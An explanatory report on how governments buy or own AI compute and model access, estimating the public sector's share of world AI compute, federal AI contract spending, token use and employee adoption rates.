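# Public-sector access to AI compute and government purchase of AI capacity

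## How governments obtain AI capacity

Governments obtain AI capacity mainly by owning computers, by renting them or paying for others to use them, and by buying the output of models that companies run. "AI capacity" means the computers and access to models that people need to build, study or use AI systems. Governments want it for their own staff and for people outside government, mostly university researchers. State and academic laboratories ran the leading machines in the 2010s, but companies now own most of the world's AI computing power, and governments increasingly buy from them.

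### Compute, models and tokens

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that trains and runs AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists it as one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Unlike the other two, compute is physical. People can share an algorithm or a dataset at almost no cost, but a chip is in one place and its owner can stop others from using it. A government can therefore buy compute, ration it and give it away.

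Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). Their speeds vary so much that the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, so analysts often use H100-equivalents instead. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia.

AI models need compute for training and inference. During training, chips process vast amounts of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or writing code. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. A single answer takes very little compute, but a company may run many copies of a model at once for millions of people, which takes a lot of compute in total.

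Companies usually bill for inference by the token. A token is the unit of text that models read and write, roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens is about 75 English words.

A civil servant in a US federal agency can use USAi to summarise a 6,000-word consultation response. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central purchasing agency, runs the platform for other agencies. She pastes in the document and types her question. USAi adds standing instructions, and software splits the whole text into tokens, about 8,000 for the document alone. The request then goes to a commercial data centre; USAi's *API Documentation* mentions models on Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds. Chips there that hold a copy of the trained model process the tokens and generate a reply one token at a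 time. Under GSA's *USAi Trial Privacy Policy*, which dates from the platform's free trial, the companies that supply the models have no access to prompts, replies or uploaded documents.

The system also counts input and output tokens. In one example from the USAi documentation, a one-word greeting and an instruction to speak only like a pirate use 14 input tokens, and the reply uses 15.

The civil servant's summary costs more than that. Suppose it runs to 450 words, or 600 tokens, and the model first generates 2,400 tokens of hidden working, called "reasoning tokens", which customers also pay for. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5, one of the models on USAi, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The 8,000 input tokens cost 1.6 cents and the 3,000 output tokens cost 3 cents, for a total of 4.6 cents before any discount or platform fee. A thousand officials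 each making ten such requests every working day would spend about $115,000 a year.

The same activity can be measured in compute, which describes the machines, or in tokens, which describe the work they produce. No fixed rate converts one into the other, because a large model needs more computation per token than a small one.

### Owning, renting and buying

The oldest way for a government to obtain AI capacity is to own the computer. The US Department of Energy owns El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) identified it as the largest known AI supercomputer owned by the public sector. An owner decides who may use the machine and for what, and can run secret work on it. The owner also has to find a site, electricity and engineers, and replace the chips as they age.

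A government that rents computing capacity pays a cloud company for time on the company's machines. It can also fund compute credits, which let other people use a provider's computers or models up to a set value. India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, offers such credits for commercial computing, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. People with rented chips can still train their own model or examine how an open one works.

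Governments can also buy the output of a company's finished model instead of machine time. Sellers charge by the seat, a fixed fee per user regardless of use, or by the token. The US government began with flat fees per agency. In August 2025, Anthropic offered its Claude models to federal agencies for $1 per agency for up to a year, according to GSA (2025). In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027*, a GSA official said such deals were meant to address an "inertia problem", in which agencies do not want to buy everybody a licence just to try a chatbot.

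Token pricing is now replacing flat fees. Since October 2026, agencies have been able to buy OpenAI's ChatGPT models at half the usual price per token, with no minimum order, under an agreement with GSA. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported a similar deal for Claude later that month. But in late November, Google's Gemini still had a flat fee of 47 cents per agency on GSA's price list, *Buy SI* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the label GSA now uses for AI).

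A buyer of tokens gets inference on a company's model, but the company keeps the model and can change or withdraw it. This matters a good deal to a scientist who needs to repeat last year's experiment on the same system, though hardly at all for drafting letters.

In practice, programmes combine these routes. USAi is a government platform, but companies own the models and the clouds behind it, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus usage costs (Bracken, 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*). Davies and Vipra found that most of the public schemes they studied were also hybrids, with private companies supplying machines or expertise under some public oversight.

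### Capacity for government and capacity for others

A tax office using a chatbot to answer letters and a doctoral student training a model on a state supercomputer both use AI capacity at public expense, but they have little else in common.

Public compute is compute that a government pays for and makes available to chosen users, whoever owns the machines. The UK has its AI Research Resource, and the US has piloted a National AI Research Resource. By early 2025 the US pilot had combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in contributions from companies. It also gives researchers subsidised access to commercial models. The European Union's supercomputing partnership, EuroHPC, reserves half its resources for researchers based in the EU and lets member states allocate the rest. Some schemes, such as those in India and Saudi Arabia, admit start-ups. But Davies and Vipra found that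 academics remain the main users of many of these resources, and there is some risk that the benefits will keep going to people who already know how to apply.

Government agencies also need different kinds of capacity from researchers and start-ups. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that agencies tend to want compute for particular applied tasks, often with strict security and data requirements. Most researchers and start-ups want a small cluster of GPUs and some help using it. One kind of capacity is therefore a poor substitute for the other. GSA says its AI agreements have expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, but those agreements do little for a university group that wants to train its own model.

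### Who counts as the public sector

The public sector here means government agencies at every level, from ministries to town councils, and the bodies they fund and direct. Governments usually direct the bodies they fund, but in AI they often do one without the other, including in the places that hold the most compute.

National laboratories can be hard to classify as public or private. The Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and pays for its supercomputers, but a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages the laboratory and employs the staff. Most people would still call Oak Ridge public, and a count of public computing capacity that left out the national laboratories would omit the largest public machines in the United States.

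Public universities are hard to classify as either government or company capacity. Governments pay part of their costs, but universities also rely on fees, donations and research contracts, and their academics choose much of their own research. Some run machines on behalf of the state. For example, a centre at the University of Edinburgh manages ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputing service for researchers. But a ministry could not simply take over a university's GPUs for its own work, so it would be odd to count them as government capacity in the same sense as El Capitan.

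Pilz and colleagues count any system owned by a government entity or a university, whether state or private, as public. They count a private project as mixed if a government provided more than a quarter of its funding. Since they classify by owner, a ministry that rents thousands of chips from Amazon adds nothing to the public total. Their method overstates public capacity at universities and understates it in cloud computing, and nobody has good data on how far the two errors cancel out. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* reported that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity.

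### How companies overtook state laboratories

Defence money paid for much of the early development of supercomputers in the United States, where national laboratories used them for weapons simulation and later for climate models. Other countries built national facilities for their own scientists. Davies and Vipra describe the traditional system as a few very large centres that served academics and government agencies. Buying a new machine often took more than five years, and the designs relied more on general-purpose processors than on the GPUs later needed for AI.

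Summit, which Oak Ridge opened in 2018, was already a partial exception. It had 27,648 Nvidia GPUs, cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars, and was the leading AI supercomputer of 2019 in Pilz and colleagues' data. Its chips were an older generation, so together they equal only about 3,500 H100s. Summit was built for science across many fields, and hardly anyone at the time used machines of that size to train a single commercial model.

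In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 showed how much a model could gain from scale. Pilz and colleagues describe a reinforcing cycle that followed, in which investment paid for bigger machines, companies used them to train more capable models, and those models attracted customers and more investment. Public laboratories had no such cycle, and their budgets grew slowly. They typically built a few systems for research, while the big technology companies built dozens to train models and serve users.

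Governments kept building faster machines, and American or Chinese government systems still topped the list every June through 2023. A Meta cluster led in June 2024, and by March 2025 the leader was Colossus, a 200,000-chip system owned by the AI company xAI. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, more than ten times as much as El Capitan. These dates probably overstate how long governments led, since the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of AI supercomputer capacity and companies disclose less than public owners do. A company may well have passed the government laboratories earlier without announcing it. The overall shift towards companies is still clear, as their share of the performance in the dataset rose from under 40 per cent in 2019 to about 80 per cent in 2025.

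### The question in dispute

The fact that companies build most AI capacity does not show that governments have too little. Companies also build most lorries, and few people think the state should own as many. The case for more public capacity has to rest on specific work that public bodies should do or fund but cannot with what they have. Supporters point to research that markets neglect, including AI safety, and to the risk of depending on a few foreign suppliers for sensitive work. Critics reply that most of the money would go to those same suppliers.

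Davies and Vipra write that the question is increasingly how to provide public compute, not whether to provide it. That may be true for the officials and specialists they interviewed, many of whom design or run such schemes. Outside that group, it is still an open question whether public bodies should hold more AI capacity, and for what purpose. The purpose matters just as much, because a weapons laboratory, a team that tests models for dangerous abilities and a benefits office would each spend an extra $100 million on very different things.

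## Governments' share of AI compute compared with their share of the economy

One way to judge whether governments hold too little AI compute is to divide their share of it by their share of economic activity. The result, the share ratio, is 1 when the two shares are equal and 0.5 when governments have half the compute that their share of the economy would suggest.

Estimates of governments' share of AI compute depend heavily on the method. One well-documented estimate gives the public sector about 20 per cent of known AI supercomputer capacity, which would be more than its share of the economy. Another estimate, based on all AI chips sold worldwide, gives it about 2 per cent. The lower figure is probably much closer to the truth, although it leaves out the machines that governments rent.

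### How large government is

Value added is the value of what an organisation produces minus what it buys from others. Most public services have no market price, so statisticians estimate their value added mainly by adding up staff pay and the wear on buildings and equipment. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Value Added by Industry* series, government at all levels produced 11.3 per cent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2025. By mid-2026, government value added was about $3.5 trillion a year, according to the bureau. Without public enterprises such as the Postal Service, the share is between 10 and 11 per cent.

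Government consumption and investment is a wider measure because it includes what agencies buy from companies, such as fighter jets and consultants' reports. It was 17.1 per cent of GDP in 2025, according to the bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product*, and the quarterly figure was 17.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026.

Total government spending is much larger, at an annual rate of $10.9 trillion in the second quarter of 2025, or about 36 per cent of GDP, according to the bureau's *Government total expenditures* series. Public employment falls between these two figures, at roughly 15 per cent of US payroll jobs.

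Suppose a government held 10 per cent of its country's AI compute. Its share ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 0.3:

| Measure of US government's size | Share of the economy | Share ratio with 10% of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | 11.3% | 0.9 |
| Employment | about 15% | 0.7 |
| Consumption and investment | 17.1% | 0.6 |
| Total spending | about 36% | 0.3 |

Total government spending is a poor measure of how much work government does, because much of it is transfers such as pensions and benefits. If Congress raised every Social Security pension by 10%, total spending would rise by more than $100 billion a year, but officials would have no more claims to process. The extra money would count toward GDP as consumer spending when pensioners spent it.

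Health care shows how transfers distort comparisons between countries. When a British surgeon in the National Health Service replaces a hip, her work counts towards government's value added. When an American surgeon does the same operation under Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for older people, the government pays a hospital that is usually private. That payment counts towards total government spending but not towards government's value added. In Britain the public sector employs about 18 per cent of workers, and total public spending is about 45 per cent of GDP. If the British government had 10 per cent of the country's compute, the ratio of its share of compute to its share of the economy would be about 0.6 measured by employment and 0.2 measured by total spending.

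For government-owned computers, the most natural comparison is government value added, since it covers what government does with its own staff and equipment. Government consumption and investment is a better comparison for rented machines and bought tokens, since it includes purchases from companies. A sensible denominator for the United States is therefore between 11 and 17 per cent.

The compute share and the economic share also have to cover the same institutions. Federal agencies alone produced $1.03 trillion of value added in 2025, about 3.4 per cent of GDP, according to the bureau's *Gross value added* series. Dividing the federal share of compute by the whole government's share of GDP therefore gives too low a ratio. Including private universities only in the compute share makes the ratio too high. A cluster at Stanford, for example, counts towards Pilz and colleagues' public share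 of compute, but Stanford's payroll is not part of government's value added.

### The public share of known AI supercomputers

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI and its inputs, attributes the rise in companies' share of AI computing power, from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, to faster growth in private clusters. Their total computing power grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, compared with 1.8 for public clusters. If governments and universities hold the other 20 per cent, the public share of computing power would be 1.8 times government's share of the economy measured by value added, or 1.2 times measured by government consumption and investment. Both ratios use US economic figures as a proxy for the world's.

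Pilz and colleagues, who worked with Epoch to build the dataset behind the estimate, put the share held by strictly public owners slightly lower, at about 15 per cent in 2025. Most of the estimate's other 5 percentage points are under mixed ownership. At 15 per cent, the ratio is 1.3 or 0.9.

If both growth rates held, the public share would keep shrinking. For example, 20 units of public capacity and 80 of private capacity in 2025 would become 36 and 216 in 2026, reducing the public share from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. In 2027 it would be 10 per cent.

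This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the inputs do not fit each other well. If the public share had started at 60 per cent in 2019, six years at those growth rates would have reduced it to about 12 per cent in 2025, not 20. If it kept falling at the slower pace implied by the drop from 60 to 20 per cent, it would be about 16 per cent in 2026 and 12 per cent in 2027.

Governments have also become more active since 2025. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects, of which 59 per cent are for infrastructure such as data centres. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. But announcements are weak evidence of working computers, and CNAS's investment totals mix plans with money already spent. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the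 disclosed investment.

A few very large projects could make any extrapolation of the public share useless. Epoch AI lists a planned US-Emirati campus in Abu Dhabi that might reach 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030, about as much as all the AI compute sold in the world by the end of 2025. Epoch based this very rough estimate on the site's planned power supply, and classes the campus as part public and part private. If the campus goes ahead at that size, the public share of AI compute will depend a good deal on how analysts classify it.

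### Which machines the sample misses

The larger problem with the 20 per cent figure is the sample. Pilz and colleagues ran automated web searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", used a language model to extract system names, and checked the results by hand. They added machines from existing lists, including Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that relies on owners to submit their own results.

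This approach finds computers that their owners have publicized. A national laboratory usually announces a new machine in a press release and submits it to the Top500 list. A company may prefer not to reveal its machine to competitors, and running the Top500 benchmark would take the machine away from paying work.

The dataset covers some chips and companies much better than others. It includes between 20 and 37 per cent of the H100s and similar chips that Nvidia had produced by 2025, but less than 4 per cent of the AI chips that Google designs for itself. It includes about 43 per cent of Meta's H100s and none of Apple's. According to public reports, the Chinese company ByteDance had 310,000 recent Nvidia chips at the end of 2024, but the dataset includes only 8,000 of them.

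Pilz and colleagues have no similar table for governments, but they write that their dataset probably covers government systems "much better" than industry's. That makes it hard to defend Epoch AI's description of the overall distribution as "broadly representative" when comparing public and private owners. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset but still describes it this way. The description is defensible for the split between countries, since an outside estimate of China's total suggests coverage of 10 to 20 per cent there as well.

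The public sector must own far less than 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, judging by Epoch AI's later work, *AI Chip Owners*. It starts from chip sales, so it includes chips in unannounced data centres. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. If the public sector owned 20 per cent, only 9 per cent would be left for everyone else, including xAI, the cloud company CoreWeave and every technology company in China. xAI's two data centres in Memphis alone held almost 3 per cent.

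### Public clusters and national income

*Estimating public cluster FLOPS vs. GDP* (Raffel, 2026) compares countries and leaves out companies. It plots the capacity of about 80 public GPU clusters against the GDP of their host countries. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, was mainly interested in clusters that academics can apply to use. He measured capacity in FLOP/s, the number of calculations a machine can do per second, at the 16-bit precision common in AI training.

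Richer countries tend to have more public capacity. Raffel found a group of "overachievers" well above this trend line: Finland, Switzerland, Italy, Germany and the United States. Each of these except the United States owes its position largely to one big machine, such as LUMI in Finland or JUPITER in Germany. Canada is right on the line. Raffel did not name the countries below it. The pattern looked similar when he counted chips or their total memory instead.

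The line is an average across governments, so a country on it is typical but may still have too little compute. Finland leads partly because it hosts LUMI, which belongs to the EU's EuroHPC partnership and is used by researchers from many countries. Dividing LUMI's capacity by Finland's GDP therefore overstates Finland's position. Italy's Leonardo and Germany's JUPITER are also EuroHPC machines. In the United States, El Capitan mainly simulates nuclear weapons, and few academics could get time on it through an ordinary application.

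After making the plot, Raffel learned of Epoch's list and found that it mostly overlapped with his own. Because the two lists were compiled separately and include many of the same public machines, they probably cover most of the large ones. This supports the view that Epoch's sample includes most of the big public systems but only a small share of the private ones.

Raffel mainly wanted to see where Canada would stand after spending C$980 million on new public computing. At about C$100,000 per chip, including the rest of the system, the money would buy around 10,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. They would add 22.5 exaFLOP/s, or 22.5 billion billion calculations per second, and move Canada up among the overachievers. South Korea's government says it is installing 50,000 GPUs for the public sector, equivalent to about 114,000 H100s if they were all B200s.

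### Counting against the world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running by then.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* derives such totals by estimating how many chips the main designers have delivered, using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then multiplies each number by the chip's top speed relative to an H100's, usually at 8-bit precision. In most of its ranges, the high estimate is about twice the low one. The 8-bit comparison lowers the scores of older public machines, because a chip that cannot do 8-bit work scores about half what it would in a 16-bit comparison.

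Raffel does not give a total for his clusters, so this estimate starts from the older dataset. Pilz and colleagues counted 850,000 H100-equivalents in the United States in March 2025, about three-quarters of their sample, so the whole sample came to about 1.1 million. If the public sector owned 15 to 20 per cent of that, it had 170,000 to 225,000. Growth of 1.8 times a year would have raised the figure to between 275,000 and 370,000 by the end of 2025.

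That is 1.4 to 1.9 per cent of the compute sold worldwide, or at most about 3 per cent of the compute that was running. If US figures are again used in place of world figures, the share ratio is between 0.1 and 0.3. The public sector would have needed about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, or roughly fifty machines the size of El Capitan, to own 11 per cent of the chips sold.

The count is certainly too low, though nobody knows by how much. By March 2025 the dataset left out systems smaller than about 2,000 H100s, which excludes many university clusters. It also omits secret military systems. Pilz and colleagues group state-owned companies with other companies, which could matter a lot in China. But even if the true figure is twice as high, the public sector would own only 3 to 6 per cent of the world's AI compute.

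Most of the gap between 20 per cent and 2 per cent comes from company chips missing from the older sample. If the global stock tripled during 2025, as Epoch estimates, the world had about 8 million H100-equivalents that March, while the sample included 1.1 million. Dividing the sample's public compute by 8 million instead of 1.1 million lowers the public share from 15–20 per cent to 2–3 per cent. The rest of the gap comes from the next ten months, when companies added chips much faster than governments did.

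Canada's planned cluster would equal about 22,700 H100s, or roughly 0.1 per cent of the world total of 20 million H100 equivalents. Canada's share of world GDP is about eighteen times larger, at about 2 per cent, but that covers the whole economy, while the cluster is a single government programme. If Canada's government makes up 11 to 17 per cent of the economy, as in the US, its proportional share of world compute would be between 0.2 and 0.35 per cent. The new cluster alone would provide a third to a half of that.

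Epoch expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow about as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025. If the stock triples again, the cluster Canada is building would be 0.04 per cent of the total by the end of 2026.

### Whether proportion is a sensible target

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses GDP as a yardstick for compute. In the scenario, Europe raises its share of global AI compute from 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2031, on the way to a share in line with its roughly 25 per cent of world GDP. The goal covers all the compute in Europe, including what American companies own there, so Europe could reach it without its governments owning any more chips.

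The best argument for matching a government's share of AI compute to its share of the economy is that this is a neutral starting point. Nobody has a reliable list of everything a government could usefully do with AI, so it is reasonable to guess that public work needs about as much compute as other work of the same size, and to ask anyone who wants much more or much less to explain why. The ratio of the two shares is also easy to track. If it fell by half in two years, that would at least be a good reason to ask whether agencies could still do their jobs.

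A ratio of 1, meaning equal shares of AI compute and the economy, is a strange standard when a handful of companies own most of the chips. The five largest owners hold 71 per cent of the world's AI compute but produce a small part of its economic output. Everyone else shares the other 29 per cent, much of which belongs to AI companies and specialist clouds. The average ratio outside the top five is therefore about 0.3, and it must be lower for ordinary industries. Governments' ratio of 0.1 to 0.3 looks similar to that of other large organisations outside the AI business.

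The compute a government needs also varies with the task. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI put about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 toward systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Governments don't run such systems, so they have no reason to match that part of the total. For other work, a proportional share might be far too small. A team that tests frontier models needs enough compute to run them properly, and that amount depends on the models and the tests, regardless of the size of the civil service.

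A proportional target would also tie public budgets to private investment. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. Governments would have to spend $110 billion to $170 billion a year to account for 11 to 17 per cent of that. If companies are building too much, governments that kept to the target would do the same.

The most serious objection to measuring governments' share by ownership is that governments also rent chips, which Epoch's ownership data count as the cloud company's. The difference between ownership and use can be large. OpenAI owns almost none of its computers, yet Epoch estimates that it used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute then running in the world. Some arrangements are also hard to attribute to either a government or a company. Abu Dhabi's government,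 for example, sponsors a $3.54 billion AI cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, which Oracle operates, according to CNAS.

Use is much harder to measure than ownership. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of who uses AI chips, and even for Google DeepMind, one of the most closely watched laboratories, the estimate ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Government use is spread over thousands of agencies, so spending records and token counts are a more practical guide than chip estimates. The difference between use and ownership matters for policy, because a ministry that closed its own cluster and rented twice as many chips would have more capacity but a lower share ratio when measured by ownership.

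## Governments' share of AI spending and token use

Nobody publishes a count of AI tokens by sector, so any figure for governments' share is an estimate. In the United States, public bodies at all levels probably use between 2 and 8 per cent of the country's tokens, and 4 per cent is a reasonable single guess. Government makes up 11 to 17 per cent of the US economy, so its estimated share of tokens is well below its share of the economy. The range for tokens is wide because agencies often pay much less per token than other customers, and some have paid almost nothing.

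### What model companies disclose

Felix Stocker writes in *Closing the Token Gap* that even the companies that sell tokens do not know how token spending is divided among industries. A federal employee might use Claude through USAi, Amazon's cloud or a contractor's software, and Anthropic may not record all of that as government use.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted in October ahead of a planned share sale and amended in November, gives some indication of the federal government's share of the company's revenue. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, no single customer brought in more than 10 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together brought in about 25 per cent. If the federal government counted as one customer, its share was no more than 10 per cent. But when an agency buys through a cloud company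 or a reseller, the customer in the accounts may well be the intermediary.

Anthropic's dealings with the federal government were also unusual in 2026, so a breakdown of its customers that year would be a poor guide to government's share at other companies. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a district court largely sided with the company over that designation in August, but an appeals panel upheld it in September. GSA still agreed on new Claude prices for agencies in October.

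In March, during the dispute, Anthropic said the government's actions could jeopardise "hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue in the near term, according to Tom's Hardware. Its revenue was then running at about $19 billion a year. If "near term" means a year, a loss of $200 million to $900 million would be 1 to 5 per cent of that. Anthropic was suing at the time and had reason to make the harm look large, and the sum may include revenue from private customers that the dispute scared away. Government's share of Anthropic's revenue was therefore probably towards the bottom of that range.

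### Federal AI contracts

The best-known count of US federal spending on AI comes from researchers who have tracked contracts for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, since 2022. The latest round, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, covers AI contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 and groups them by industry code, using records from Leadership Connect, a commercial database.

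Totals for government AI contracts can measure either money obligated or potential value. Money obligated is what the government has legally committed to pay. Potential value is the most a contract could be worth if the agency used every option and ordered up to the ceiling. If an agency signs a five-year contract worth up to $50 million and orders $4 million of work in the first year, the obligation is $4 million and the potential value is $50 million.

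*Federal AI Spending in 2026* (Dawson, Denford and Desouza) reports that, in the latest round, agencies had obligated $7.2 billion under contracts with a potential value of $91.8 billion. A follow-up on how the government manages AI, *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), gives the number of contracts and agencies in each round. The 2022 sums come from earlier work by Brookings.

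| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI contracts | 472 | 961 | 1,743 |
| Agencies with AI contracts | 17 | 23 | 28 |
| Money obligated | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |

Obligations grew more than tenfold between the last two rounds, and potential value grew twentyfold. The $7.2 billion covers about two and a half years, an average of $2.9 billion a year, though agencies probably obligated more of it towards the end of that period.

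The Department of Defense had 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9 per cent of the potential value. The Department of Commerce had $197 million, Health and Human Services $138 million, NASA $45 million and the National Archives $110,000. Dawson and colleagues call the civilian agencies "a rounding error". That may be too strong, because contracts with very high ceilings weigh heavily in potential value, and the Department of Defense may never order most of what they allow. Its share of the money obligated could be quite a bit lower.

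*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from GovWin, a market-research service for government contractors, put AI contract obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, eight times the $675 million in the 2024 Brookings round. It also found that they grew only 6 per cent over the three years. The two counts cover different periods, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of AI. If GovWin's count is more accurate, part of the rapid growth in the Brookings series could come from agencies labelling as AI the analysis and software they were already buying.

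Neither total measures tokens. In the Brookings data, 98 per cent of the spending falls under two industry codes, professional and technical services and information. The biggest suppliers include Palantir, MITRE, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC, which sell software, research and staff time. Some of their work runs on commercial models, so part of the contract money buys tokens, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

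The contract data also miss some of the AI that agencies obtain and use. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that agencies sometimes obtained more advanced AI through agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations. Only 28 of 441 federal agencies had an AI contract in 2026, but staff at other agencies could use USAi, which was free for agencies until September (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

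### Federal contracts against private spending

Denford and colleagues cite a forecast that the world will spend $2.5 trillion on AI in 2026. Infrastructure accounts for 54 per cent of that, mostly spent by companies building data centres to sell services to others. Services and software account for 41 per cent, or about $1 trillion, and are closer to what agencies buy. Federal obligations of $2.9 billion a year would be 0.3 per cent of that $1 trillion.

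For comparison, the federal government produces 3.4 per cent of US output, and the US economy is about a quarter of the world's, so the government produces a little under 1 per cent of world output. Its share ratio for AI services and software is therefore about 0.3. The ratio would be about 0.8 if agencies had obligated the whole $7.2 billion in a single year.

The contracts are not directly comparable with investment in AI, because a cloud company that buys chips hopes to earn the money back later from customers, including agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) puts that investment at close to $600 billion in the United States this year. Federal obligations would be 0.5 per cent of that.

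Model companies' revenue is a better measure of token use. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is more than twice what the federal government had obligated for AI in two and a half years.

Small AI budgets can buy a lot of work. Federal News Network's *AI reprices public-sector knowledge work*, a consultant's commentary, cites Ryan Stevens of the payments firm Ramp, who studied company payments. Among the firms most exposed to AI, each one-dollar drop in spending on online freelancers was associated with about three cents more spending on AI models. This is a correlation among private firms, and the three cents may not have replaced all of the work. Even so, an AI bill that is small relative to an agency's payroll is not good evidence that AI does almost nothing there. The finding matters less for government's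 share of tokens, because private buyers get as much work per dollar.

### Which work uses the tokens

Stocker compares each field's share of AI token use with its share of white-collar wages, and expects the two to converge. He borrows the method from Mary Meeker, an analyst who compared each medium's share of people's time with its share of advertising money. In 2011 she argued that mobile advertising would catch up with the attention people gave their phones, and by 2018 it had.

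The wage figures come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of about 830 occupations in 22 groups. Stocker counts 13 of these groups as white-collar. His data on AI use come from a sample of about a million Claude conversations from November 2025, which Anthropic (2026) analysed. The sample covers Anthropic's chat site and its API, the interface through which other software calls the model.

On this comparison, software work has a far larger share of AI use than of wages, while other white-collar fields have a smaller one. Stocker acknowledges that about 36 per cent of the use has no category and that the sample mixes work with private use. Stocker also notes that the wage data describe jobs, while Anthropic's data describe tasks, and one job can involve dozens of tasks.

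The sample also counts requests instead of tokens. Fixing a bug may require the model to read a hundred files, and polishing an e-mail only a few paragraphs, but each counts as one request. Software's share of tokens is therefore probably higher than the chart shows, and it has probably grown since. Anthropic's revenue roughly doubled between the end of 2025 and March 2026, and Stocker attributes much of the increase to programming. In February 2026 coding was still the most common use of Claude, at 35 per cent, and more of it was moving to the API, according to The Decoder.

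The comparison groups workers by occupation, not employer, so it does not show government's share. A benefits officer counts as an office worker and a state attorney as a lawyer. The chart still gives reason to expect a low government share, because public bodies employ many teachers, police officers and clerks but relatively few programmers, and so do little of the work that uses the most tokens. If Stocker is right that other fields will catch up, government's share should rise as they do. That rise may be slower than the shift to mobile advertising, because advertisers could move their budgets whenever they liked, while agencies usually have to wait for legislators to approve theirs.

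Geographic data is weaker evidence of government use. In September 2025 Anthropic found that people in Washington, DC used Claude 3.82 times as much as the city's population would suggest, the highest rate in the country. The civil service may not be the reason, since Utah came second at 3.78 and Washington also has many lawyers, lobbyists and consultants.

### How often public employees use AI

Surveys of AI use show a much smaller gap between government and business than the spending data do. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis for the polling company Gallup, compares US employees in the last quarter of 2025. It found that 43 per cent of public-sector employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 41 per cent in the private sector. But 25 per cent of private-sector employees used it at least a few times a week, compared with 21 per cent in the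 public sector.

These averages somewhat understate how far government lags behind the private sector, because a smaller proportion of private-sector jobs are white-collar. The gap is wider between more similar workplaces. Where an organisation had adopted AI and managers actively supported it, 80 per cent of private employees were frequent users, compared with 65 per cent of public employees. Public employees were also less likely to say that their organisation had a clear AI strategy (37 per cent, compared with 53 per cent of private employees).

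Use has grown since then. By August 2026, 32 per cent of US employees used AI at least a few times a week, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Daily use ranged from 24 to 44 per cent in technology, finance and professional services, and from 8 to 17 per cent in the other seven industries.

Public employees hold about 15 per cent of US payroll jobs. At Gallup's rates for late 2025, they would make up about 13 per cent of the country's frequent AI users, close to a proportional share. But a survey counts both a clerk who asks a chatbot three questions a week and a programmer who runs coding agents all day as frequent users, though the programmer may use thousands of times more tokens.

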